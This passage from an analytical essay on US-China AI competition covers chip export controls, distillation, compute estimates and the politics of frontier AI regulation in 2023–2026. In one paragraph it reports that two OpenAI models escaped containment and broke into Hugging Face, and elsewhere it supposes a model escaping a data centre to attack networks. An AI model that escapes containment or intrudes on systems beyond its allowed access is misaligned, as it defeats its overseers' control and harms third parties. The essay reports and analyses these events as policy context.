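Rented and smuggled chips also make it harder to judge what Chinese developers can do without American technology. According to *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (Singh), the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue found that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Minimax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which American law bars from export to China. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that China's embassy called similar accusations against Moonshot entirely unfounded.

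### Learning from American models

Distillation lets a developer do less computing by training on answers from a stronger model, whose owner has already paid for the expensive training. *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters report published by NDTV, describes the practice based on a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one case from 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and made 10,750 training examples in two languages, which they used to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

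In September 2026, American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict distillation in their terms of use, but it is not illegal in itself. In July, Chinese officials had told American officials that distillation was a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments.

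Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. An American official told Reuters that it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. According to Heffernan, the Institute for Progress calculates that America's roughly 16-fold advantage in training compute should produce a lead of about 13 months. The actual lead is about 6.5 months, and the institute attributes the difference to distillation. This inference is weak because anything else Chinese developers do well would also shrink the lead.

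Distillation also changes incentives in the United States. When a developer spends heavily on a better model, rivals can use its outputs as training data, so the developer has reason to hide the model's reasoning and watch for customers who send suspicious numbers of questions. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that American developers have hidden their models' reasoning and that Anthropic strengthened its defences in October. Hiding the reasoning also prevents outside safety researchers from reading it for signs of deception.

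### The gap in chips and the gap in models

Satellite pictures provide some of the best evidence on computing power. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia for the research group Epoch AI. They counted and measured the cooling units on the roofs to estimate how much heat the buildings could shed, and therefore how much power the computers inside could use. They then used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips probably filled the buildings.

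The estimate was about 113,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The site is probably among the largest in China but has about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will have the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028.

Horinger is still large enough for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the size at which Biden's order required reports. The run would take about 36 days if a developer used the whole site at 40 percent of its theoretical speed. Colossus 2 could do it in less than three. China can therefore train a model of that size despite the controls, but they limit how many such runs its developers can do and how much computing is left for customers and experiments.

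The gap between the models is much smaller. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models that anyone can download with the best closed models on sale. On 3 December 2026, the leading downloadable model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and it matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American downloadable model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Using its own index, Epoch AI found that downloadable models had lagged by an average of four months since January. Tom's Hardware reports another Epoch AI comparison, which put the Chinese model GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

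A lag of three months on public benchmarks may understate the real gap. Raschka notes that the leading labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and benchmarks test the narrow skills that distillation copies best. Still, Chinese developers are clearly not years behind, despite a 16-fold difference in compute.

### Two readings of the controls

One reading is that the controls have held China back. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than money. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said in September 2026 that the company could not meet demand even in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. ServerNews cites an Epoch AI estimate that the chips Huawei makes in 2026 will have less than 4 percent of the computing power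 of the chips Nvidia supplies worldwide. In November, Reuters reported that the Chinese developer Zhipu had postponed releases because it had less access to advanced chips.

The other reading is that the controls led China to build the chip industry they were meant to prevent. A Tom's Hardware article that SoylentNews reproduced in 2026 describes how quickly Chinese buyers turned away from Nvidia, which had 66 percent of the country's AI chip market in 2024. Nvidia says it is now "effectively foreclosed" from selling data-centre chips there. DeepSeek gave Huawei early access to its V4 model so that Huawei could tune its chips for the model, but did not offer Nvidia the same access. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* discusses a claim by the food-delivery company Meituan that it trained a one-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips.

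Some of the evidence for self-reliance is weak. *Can China's chips power its AI boom?*, from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, dismisses talk of smuggling as absurd and gives the example of a centre in Wuxi where 2,000 domestic chips run close to full capacity. That is less than 2 percent of the number at Horinger. China was also developing its own chips long before 2022. Huawei launched the first of its Ascend 910 series in 2019, so the controls cannot have caused the whole effort.

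Huawei cannot make enough AI chips to compensate for their lower performance, because it lacks the fast memory they need. Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that China could make up for weaker chips by using four or ten times as many, since it has plenty of energy. China did generate 2.4 times as much electricity as the United States in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*. But by Cottier and Bye's figures, it takes more than three of Huawei's 910C chips to match one Nvidia B200. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2028, down from 73 times in 2026, and to get nine times as much computing from each gigabyte. Together, these figures imply that Huawei's output would be about 1 percent of Nvidia's in 2028 if it used only domestic memory.

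The two readings are compatible. The controls on finished chips made Chinese companies want domestic ones, and related controls on chipmaking equipment and memory made those hard to produce. Weak software makes the switch harder still. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years, when they can get them. I think the shortage has been the larger effect so far. That could change if Chinese factories become able to produce the memory these chips need. Nobody can observe how good Chinese models would be today without the controls.

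Neither reading has much to do with safety. A shortage of chips gives a developer no reason to test for dangerous capabilities, and it may leave less computing power for such tests. The controls slightly helped American developers rather than restraining them, because they could buy chips that Nvidia could not sell to China.

### Tightening, loosening and tightening again

American chip policy has reversed several times since 2023. In January 2025, under the outgoing Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which would have extended export controls to most of the world and to the weights of some closed models. The government never enforced it. The Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer.

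In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) began considering licences case by case for chips with scores below 21,000. These included Nvidia's H200, which scores about 15,800, more than three times the 2023 limit. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warned that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until at least 2028. Months later, no H200s had arrived in China. American officials required Chinese customers to use the chips only inside China, while Beijing had told its companies to keep Nvidia hardware mostly for their operations abroad. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described a shortage of Chinese orders, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

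The core of the 2023 rule is still in force. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that it covers foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. On 16 November 2026, the government finally dealt with rented chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that exporters now need a licence to supply a data centre that gives companies based in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than the equivalent of about 750 H100s. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take more than ten years on 750 H100s. The limit applies to one data centre or several linked ones, so a company could try to avoid it by renting small amounts from many unconnected sites.

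The rule followed the resignation of Huang, whose ties to a former executive of Megaspeed had come under scrutiny. The government suspects Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reports that Trump suggested his commerce secretary may have delayed action against Megaspeed to protect relations with Beijing. Chinese companies' access to American chips depends on a dispute they cannot predict, which gives them a reason to invest in domestic chips even when Washington is willing to sell.

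### Rivalry as a reason not to regulate

The chip controls assume that the United States gains by staying ahead of China. Opponents of AI regulation often make the same assumption and conclude that a government should leave its own developers alone. Their argument has four premises:

1. The country that leads in frontier AI will gain a large military and economic advantage.
2. Restraining developers at home would cost a country some of its lead or put it further behind.
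3. The rival government will not restrain its developers in return.
4. Falling behind would be worse than the added danger of developing without restraint.

If all four conditions hold for both governments, each does best by holding back from regulating, and both face more danger than they would have chosen if they had decided together. Competing labs are in a similar position, except that a government can at least bind every developer in its own territory.

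A lead in AI is plausibly valuable. Bessent said in November 2026 that American labs had to keep theirs because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said attackers were already using. The size of the advantage is much less certain, particularly if a rival can copy most of it within a few months.

Whether restraint makes a country lose its lead depends on the rule. Answering Biden's survey would not have delayed a developer's training by even a day, whereas a cap on training compute could delay it by months. The argument that restraint helps rival countries tends to obscure this difference, and companies benefit from using it against rules of any kind. OpenAI, for instance, warned of an "electron gap" with China to support its complaint about the regulation of energy projects.

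Suppose a rule makes American developers, who are three months ahead of Chinese developers, test each new model for an extra month before selling it. Their lead would fall to somewhere between two and three months, because they could continue training during the tests, and the Chinese developers would also be delayed somewhat, since they cannot distil a model that they cannot use.

The Chinese government imposed its 2023 rules on AI services offered to the public while Chinese companies were trying to catch up with ChatGPT, so it will accept some commercial cost for a purpose it cares about. But those rules largely served political control and did not restrict internal training, which makes them poor evidence that China would slow the development of its most capable models for safety.

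No one has shown that China would refuse to coordinate on AI safety. *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that at a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Xi Jinping called for the two countries to do so, and Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain the technology. Xi's offer committed him to little, and a country that is behind has an interest in slowing the leader down. Even so, an American government that cites Chinese refusal as its reason for not regulating would first have to test the offer.

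A deal would also need verification. Cottier and Bye's work on Horinger suggests that a government could detect a large data centre by satellite and roughly estimate its capacity. The top of their range is almost four times the bottom, so the estimate would be too imprecise to enforce a precise cap. Satellites also can't show whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing one for customers, so inspectors would probably need access to the buildings.

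Falling behind is worse than the danger only if a government sees its rival's success as nearly as bad as a disaster. In the simplest case of Armstrong and colleagues' race model, halving the enmity between two teams was enough to make both take full precautions. Some AI risks give rival governments good reason to care about each other's precautions. A terrorist could use a Chinese model to design a pathogen that kills Americans, and a model that escapes from an American data centre could attack Chinese networks.

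The two governments have acted on such shared risks. China signed the Bletchley Declaration, and in November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* describes a further step in September 2026. At the Shenzhen summit, only days after Washington tightened the chip rules, Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent added that they wanted humans involved in any major military operation. None of these agreements limits what a developer may train, but they show that the governments can cooperate on some dangers while competing over chips.

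Supporters of chip controls also reply that holding China back could make it easier to regulate at home, because a country with a comfortable lead can be more careful. With a six-month lead, American developers could spend three months on additional safety work and still be ahead. But each American developer's closest competitors are also American. OpenAI cannot use a six-month lead over DeepSeek for testing if Google or Anthropic would overtake it in the meantime. The government would have to impose the same delay on all of them, and no American measure of 2022 or 2023, including the chip controls, did that.

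## Regulatory will and how it changed after 2023

Congress could order every American developer to delay its models by the same number of months. Whether it does depends on regulatory will, a government's readiness to impose enforceable burdens on developers to reduce risk. Critics often say governments lack this will. Ministers rarely admit it, so outsiders have to judge by what governments do.

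### How to recognise it

Regulatory will is different from public concern, legal authority and technical capacity. Voters can worry about AI for years without their government doing anything. Legal authority can go unused. After January 2025, the Defense Production Act still allowed the government to conduct the same surveys of AI developers, but the new president did not want Biden's reporting requirement. Technical capacity is the ability to find out what a model can do. Britain's AI Safety Institute had more of it than most public bodies, but no minister gave it the power to stop a release.

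Outside observers can judge regulatory will by whether a duty is enforceable, whether it places a heavy burden on developers, and whether it survives a change of government. A duty often meets some of these criteria but not others.

| Measure | Enforceable? | Cost to developers | Has it lasted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's reporting duty | Yes | About $50,000 a year each | No; the next president revoked it |
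| California's SB 53 | Yes | Small at first | In force since January 2026, under one governor |
| EU duties on general-purpose models | Yes, with fines since August 2026 | Moderate | Yes, through the 2024 European elections |
| Trump's order of 2 June 2026 | No | Up to 30 days' delay for those who take part | No change of president yet |
| Export directive against Anthropic | Yes | Two leading models offline | No; it ended after 18 days |

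Biden's reporting duty was legally binding but cost almost nothing to meet, so it showed that the government wanted to be informed but had little will to restrain anyone. The export directive was far harsher and ended within the month. The harsher measure matters more to a developer with a finished product, but a developer planning a model two years ahead may care more about a mild rule that will still exist than a severe one that probably won't.

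Cost is the least reliable of these signs, because a cheap rule may be all that a risk requires. It is better evidence of will when legislators considered a costlier version and dropped it. The rule's purpose also matters. American chip controls cost Nvidia billions of dollars in sales, but they were meant to hold China back, so they are little evidence of the US government's readiness to restrain its own developers.

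Promises to regulate are even weaker evidence. Britain's Labour Party won the 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. More than two years later, the government had not introduced a bill to create those rules.

### Licensing and the protection of incumbents

On 16 May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed to a Senate subcommittee an agency that would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capability and could revoke the licence. Senator Dick Durbin remarked that he could not recall large companies coming to the Senate to plead for regulation, but Congress did not create the agency.

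Licensing is a strong form of regulation because a developer may not proceed until an official agrees. The usual objection is that it protects the companies that already have licences. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion column, gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for 40 years and never approved a new major long-distance carrier. Economists call this regulatory capture, meaning that an industry gains control of the body that is supposed to regulate it.

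Even a regulator that approves every applicant can favour large companies if compliance has a fixed cost. If audits and paperwork cost every company $10 million a year, that would be 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion and 50 percent for one that takes in $20 million.

Supporters of regulation reply that the law can exempt small companies. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that members of the House introduced in July 2026, would do this in tiers. According to the commentator amuseonx in *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, only "very large" developers would need continuous assessment by a licensed outside body. To count as very large, a company must have revenue above $5 billion and have spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years. Townhall warns that Anthropic would clear a threshold based on model size while start-ups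 would not, but under a law like this one, companies that clear the threshold have more duties.

The exemption doesn't remove the problem entirely. amuseonx argues that a shortage of licensed assessors could have the same effect as a ban, since a growing company might run out of money while waiting for one. The bill's sponsors anticipated this and would have Congress's auditors examine the assessor market every year. Exemptions also reduce safety, because a licensing law that is lenient to newcomers will miss some smaller models that anyone can download and strip of their guardrails. VandeHei and Allen (2026) point out in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that safety advocates have long worried about such models.

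OpenAI's later conduct gave its critics some support. In August 2024, it opposed California's main safety bill, arguing that such rules should be federal. It may have sincerely preferred one national rule, or it may have preferred rules that were unlikely to arrive soon. Either way, a company's motives don't determine whether a rule is worth having. In the race models, selfish companies would ask for a common rule because they would all gain from it.

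### What California dropped

OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a bill that California's legislature passed in August 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down completely, and hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. CSIS notes that it would also have put duties on companies that rent out computing power.

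Google and Meta also opposed the bill. Elon Musk supported it, and Anthropic wrote that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

Newsom's stated reason for vetoing SB 1047 was an argument for a broader law. But SB 53, which he signed a year later, has the same compute threshold and much lighter duties. That suggests the burden on developers mattered more to his decision than which models the bill covered.

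Requirements for outside audits were also dropped. According to CSIS, legislators added one to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. New York's RAISE Act also began with an audit requirement but lost it after fierce opposition. On audits, both laws require developers only to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. None of the newer state bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan revived the shutdown requirement. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the law's heavier duties.

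Illinois went further with SB 315, which became law in July 2026 and requires annual independent audits from 2028. Illinois thus enacted one of the costly parts of SB 1047 two years after that bill was vetoed, but not the power to keep a dangerous model off the market.

### Washington against the states

President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office. Weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would be won "by building" rather than by worrying about safety, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*.

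The new administration also tried to stop states from regulating AI, an approach known as pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same subject. In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws in a large budget bill, but the Senate removed it 99 to 1. That July, the administration's AI Action Plan proposed steering federal money away from states with burdensome AI rules. In December, Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state laws in court. A legislative outline followed in March 2026, which CSIS describes as a plan for a light national framework that would override present and future state bills.

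The 2025 ban would have removed state rules without putting any federal rule in their place. There is a reasonable case for replacing them with a single national law, because a frontier model is the same product in every state and its developer would rather not comply with 50 sets of rules.

Later proposals to suspend state AI laws offered federal rules in exchange. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) describes a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The draft would suspend state laws on model development for three years and put binding federal duties on frontier developers with at least $500 million in revenue. The two representatives turned its core into the FRONTIER Act seven weeks later.

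None of this stopped California, New York or Illinois, but it made their laws less certain. A developer that expects Congress or a court to remove a state duty has less reason to hire people to meet it.

### Mythos and the change of course in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model because it could find software vulnerabilities by itself, reportedly thousands across the major operating systems. Officials had spent a year removing safety rules, and now had to consider who should be allowed to use the model. On 30 April, the administration blocked Anthropic from giving more organisations access, according to Mondaq. Kevin Hassett, a senior economic adviser to Trump, said the White House was studying an order that would allow such models to be released only after they had been "proven safe".

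The draft order was much milder than that. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a voluntary scheme in which developers could give the government access to a model up to 90 days before release. The White House invited the heads of the leading companies to a signing ceremony on 21 May, then cancelled it about three hours beforehand, when some of them were already on planes. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had phoned the president that morning. Trump told reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Frazier and Rozenshtein concluded that a voluntary scheme was the most this administration would accept, rather than a minimum to build on.

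Events soon proved them wrong, in a way they had partly predicted. On 2 June, Trump signed a very similar order that cut the 90 days to 30. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", which tells one company that it needs an export licence for a particular item. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer to be sure of complying, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The department withdrew the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert.

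The Federal Trade Commission applied slower pressure. CBS News reported in October that the commission had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, and later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models. The commission acted under existing law, which supports the view that Washington had lacked will more than authority.

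### Licensing in practice?

The American system is officially voluntary. The June order disclaims any licensing requirement, and the law firm WilmerHale, in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, interprets it as letting developers decide when to release their models. The Center for American Progress calls it a de facto licensing system, because in practice officials now decide who gets a model early and when everyone else gets it.

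Each description fits part of the record. Anthropic was under a real licence requirement for 18 days. OpenAI was under no such requirement, as far as outsiders know, but it delayed GPT-5.6 when officials asked it to.

Companies also face pressure to take part that falls short of a threat. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden note that the order sets no penalty for staying out, but that companies that do may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or being chosen as trusted partners. The order also sets no date for releasing a model beyond the trusted partners, and Just Security warns that a model could stay limited to them indefinitely.

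The administration has built something closer to a discretionary power to license than to a licensing system. In an ordinary licensing system, applicants can read the standard and appeal a refusal. LawAI, a legal research group, objects that officials acted against a developer without due process, under powers not written with frontier AI in mind. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reports doubts about whether export law, which governs transfers of technology, covers merely using a model.

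Developers benefit from meeting a published standard, but when the standard is secret and officials can act against one company at a time, a developer has more reason to keep those officials friendly than to spend money on tests that may not count. Anthropic had reason to be especially unsure what it was being judged on, since the Pentagon had declared it a supply chain risk earlier in the year. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action over Mythos may have been legitimate, but thinks the administration's record of punishing opponents leaves little reason to trust it.

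The directive is the strongest evidence of regulatory will in the American record when measured by cost. Its purpose fits the definition less well, because it restricted who could use the models, on grounds of national security, and did not require Anthropic to make them safer.

### Companies ask for a law again

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier developers published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but it did not ask for a slowdown itself. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures, including those of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to an early tally reproduced by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to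 Pace*, the signers made up 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's.

Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the rate of progress with government support, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He also argued that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones of the time. That is a fair point about research, but a poor reason to have delayed legislation, because the EU needed more than five years to get from a proposal to enforceable duties on models.

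Sacks replied the next day that Anthropic and OpenAI were the frontier, so they could slow down whenever they liked. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) quotes his post at length. He told the companies to agree not to build superintelligence, and to stop pretending they needed an antitrust exemption to do it. The other Townhall column, which supports him, says such a conversation between competitors would be a problem under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, unless the government took part. If that is right, the companies did need some help from Washington, at least to slow down together.

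WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that Trump called the idea that AI would take over the world a "hoax" and that the Speaker of the House said legislation could not be rushed. State legislators behind the strictest AI laws instead asked developers to negotiate a pacing agreement among themselves, with outside verification. They said in *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down*, a statement from the Office of Senator Gounardes, that events were moving too fast to wait for legislation alone.

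Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out principles for a federal law on 30 November. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives the details:

- Developers would assess risks before they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release.
- Government bodies or approved outsiders would test models and audit developers, and officials could block training, internal use or release.
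- Independent evaluators would have nearly the same access as employees.
- A much more capable model would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before its developer could use it to improve the next one.
- Officials could stop a model that reached a given level of capability without matching safeguards.

Amodei would let states go further in most areas and would keep companies liable for harm caused by carelessness even if they had obeyed the law. This answers Townhall's complaint that his September essay had ignored liability. It is also firmer than a draft bill Anthropic had circulated in Congress that month. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, the draft had the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a dangerous model, and it left out pacing because Anthropic had not yet worked out how to write it into law.

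Sacks again called the plan regulatory capture and said its fixed costs would be unworkable for the many small custom models that businesses use. The proposal applies to companies at or near the frontier, so this objection is strong only if Congress writes a broader law than the one Amodei described.

His earlier objection, that companies can slow down on their own, is harder to dismiss. Anthropic postponed the main training run for its next model from November to January. It also began a trial in which a new frontier model waits 14 days before helping to improve its successor. But Amodei wants the law to require a wait roughly four to six times as long, and the race models would predict that difference.

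Other critics consider the plan too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar responded that "Laws are better" than blog posts. Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligent AI permanently. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports most of the principles but doubts that risk reports will constrain a developer that treats them as a formality. He points out that Anthropic already writes one safety framework to satisfy SB 53 and keeps another for its own use.

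### Public concern and the summits

Voters want more AI regulation than their governments have delivered. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), an AP-NORC poll from October, found that 64 percent of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8 percent thought development was too slow. An Annenberg survey that Hendrix cites found that 65 percent of respondents, including 53 percent of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. No federal law on frontier safety had followed by early December.

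Politicians have little reason to act on a poll majority if few people vote on the issue, whereas developers and investors follow bills closely. Politicians may now have more reason to act. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that discontent about AI featured in the November midterm elections, and that Democratic leaders, whose party takes control of both houses of Congress in January, have joined the calls for a law.

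After 2023, governments' will to regulate AI internationally no longer matched concern about it. The Bletchley meeting was called the "AI Safety Summit", and at the Seoul meeting in May 2024 companies still promised to set risk thresholds. France renamed the next meeting the "AI Action Summit" and used it to announce €109 billion of investment. The United States and Britain declined to sign its closing declaration. India held an "AI Impact Summit" in February 2026. CSIS describes the new emphasis as sovereignty, investment and adoption. Over the same period, Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and its American counterpart also dropped "safety" from its name.

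A government hosting a summit to attract investors has little reason to announce new costs for them there. But the Bletchley summit had not imposed any either, so governments at the later summits dropped a topic of discussion more than a set of rules.

Britain tried to revive that subject on 30 November 2026, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on oversight, disclosure and independent checks. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the call within hours. Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, and developers in Britain have no new duties for now.

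### Do governments lack will?

The claim that governments lack the will to regulate AI is wrong as a general statement. The EU passed binding duties over the objections of its own industry and began enforcing them on time. China made its companies train models to meet its political requirements while they were trying to catch up with OpenAI. The Trump administration, which had promised to free AI from government, took two of the world's most capable models off the market ten days after signing an order that disclaimed any such power.

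In the United States, where most frontier developers are, the federal government has been willing to act suddenly against one company once a danger was obvious and close, but not to impose ongoing burdens on all developers for dangers that are still uncertain. Until 2026, it put more effort into stopping states from imposing such burdens. Mythos changed minds because it found real flaws in software the government uses. A model's potential to escape human control is harder to demonstrate in advance.

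The FRONTIER Act will be a better test of regulatory will than anything so far. WLRN reports that it would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", with civil or criminal penalties for disobeying. It would bind all the largest developers, and a later president could not revoke it by executive order. Trump could veto it, and its supporters would then need two-thirds of both houses to override him.

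## What a lack of regulatory will implies for safety

If the FRONTIER Act fails, the safety of American frontier models will continue to depend mostly on their developers' own choices. The pessimistic view of that situation rests on three premises:

1. Developers' own incentives produce less safety than society needs.
2. Voluntary measures do not close the gap while developers compete with each other.
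3. Governments will not impose adequate common rules in time.

A lack of regulatory will implies that developers will do less for safety than society would want, but not how much less. They could still avoid a disaster if advanced models turn out to be easy to control, but if the models are hard to control, even a small shortfall could matter a great deal.

### What customers and courts reward

Companies that build products on a model have good reason to pay for some kinds of safety. Tsoy gives the example of travel agencies whose chatbot might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Such accidents damage an agency's reputation, and further safety training makes them rarer. In the model, a firm's cost for each unit it sells is

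a + b / N^β

where N is the amount of safety training data and a is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model. The size of the losses from accidents depends on b, and β measures how quickly more data reduces them.

In a simplified case with β = 0.5, four times as much data halves the losses. Suppose an agency loses $8 million to accidents if it trains on 10,000 examples, and each example costs $100. The agency minimizes its total cost with about 25,000 examples, which leaves accident losses of about $5 million. If the accidents cost other people as much as they cost the agency, society would be better off with 40,000 examples, but nobody pays the agency for the extra 15,000.

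The provider of the underlying model has another reason to stop safety training early. The training benefits every customer, but the provider recovers only part of that benefit when it negotiates fees. If the training costs $6 million and saves customers $10 million, a provider that captures half the savings loses $1 million. Competition among the customers has the opposite effect on their own safety spending. A firm with fewer accidents takes business from its rivals, so these firms generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit.

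Liability law can make a company pay for harm to other people, but no court can collect more than the company owns. Suppose a developer runs a 1 in 1,000 risk of causing a $2 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $2 billion. If the developer is worth $200 billion, its own expected loss is only $200 million, so it has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Victims of smaller accidents may have to show that the developer was careless, which is difficult while experts disagree about what careful development involves.

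Reputation has a mixed record of rewarding safety. Ford offered seat belts for $9 in 1956 and gained no advantage over Chevrolet (Arbel 2026, *Catalytic Regulation*), but Volvo introduced a better belt in 1959 and built its brand on safety. Unlike a seat belt, the computing power a lab gives its safety researchers is not visible to customers. OpenAI publicly promised its safety team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured at the time, but according to Arbel, the team got 1 to 2 percent.

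AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, weaken the first premise somewhat. A business that gives an agent access to its files wants the agent to follow its instructions and report truthfully on what it did. The same qualities would help people keep control of a much more powerful model, so the developer's commercial interest is closer to the public's in this case. But customers can reward good behaviour only in the models they use. In July 2026, two OpenAI models that were not working for any customer escaped containment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models.

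### Anthropic's pause and OpenAI's cancelled release

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 required a set of safeguards for each level of dangerous capability. Anthropic called it a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied that the company would otherwise pause.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. The policy cites a collective action problem. If one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research.

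Anthropic (2026) said in its announcement that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Even a long laboratory trial on biological risks gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The company also said that a single company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards it had planned for later models. The research organisation RAND, for example, considers it "currently not possible" to protect model weights against the most capable states. Anthropic also blamed an anti-regulatory political climate.

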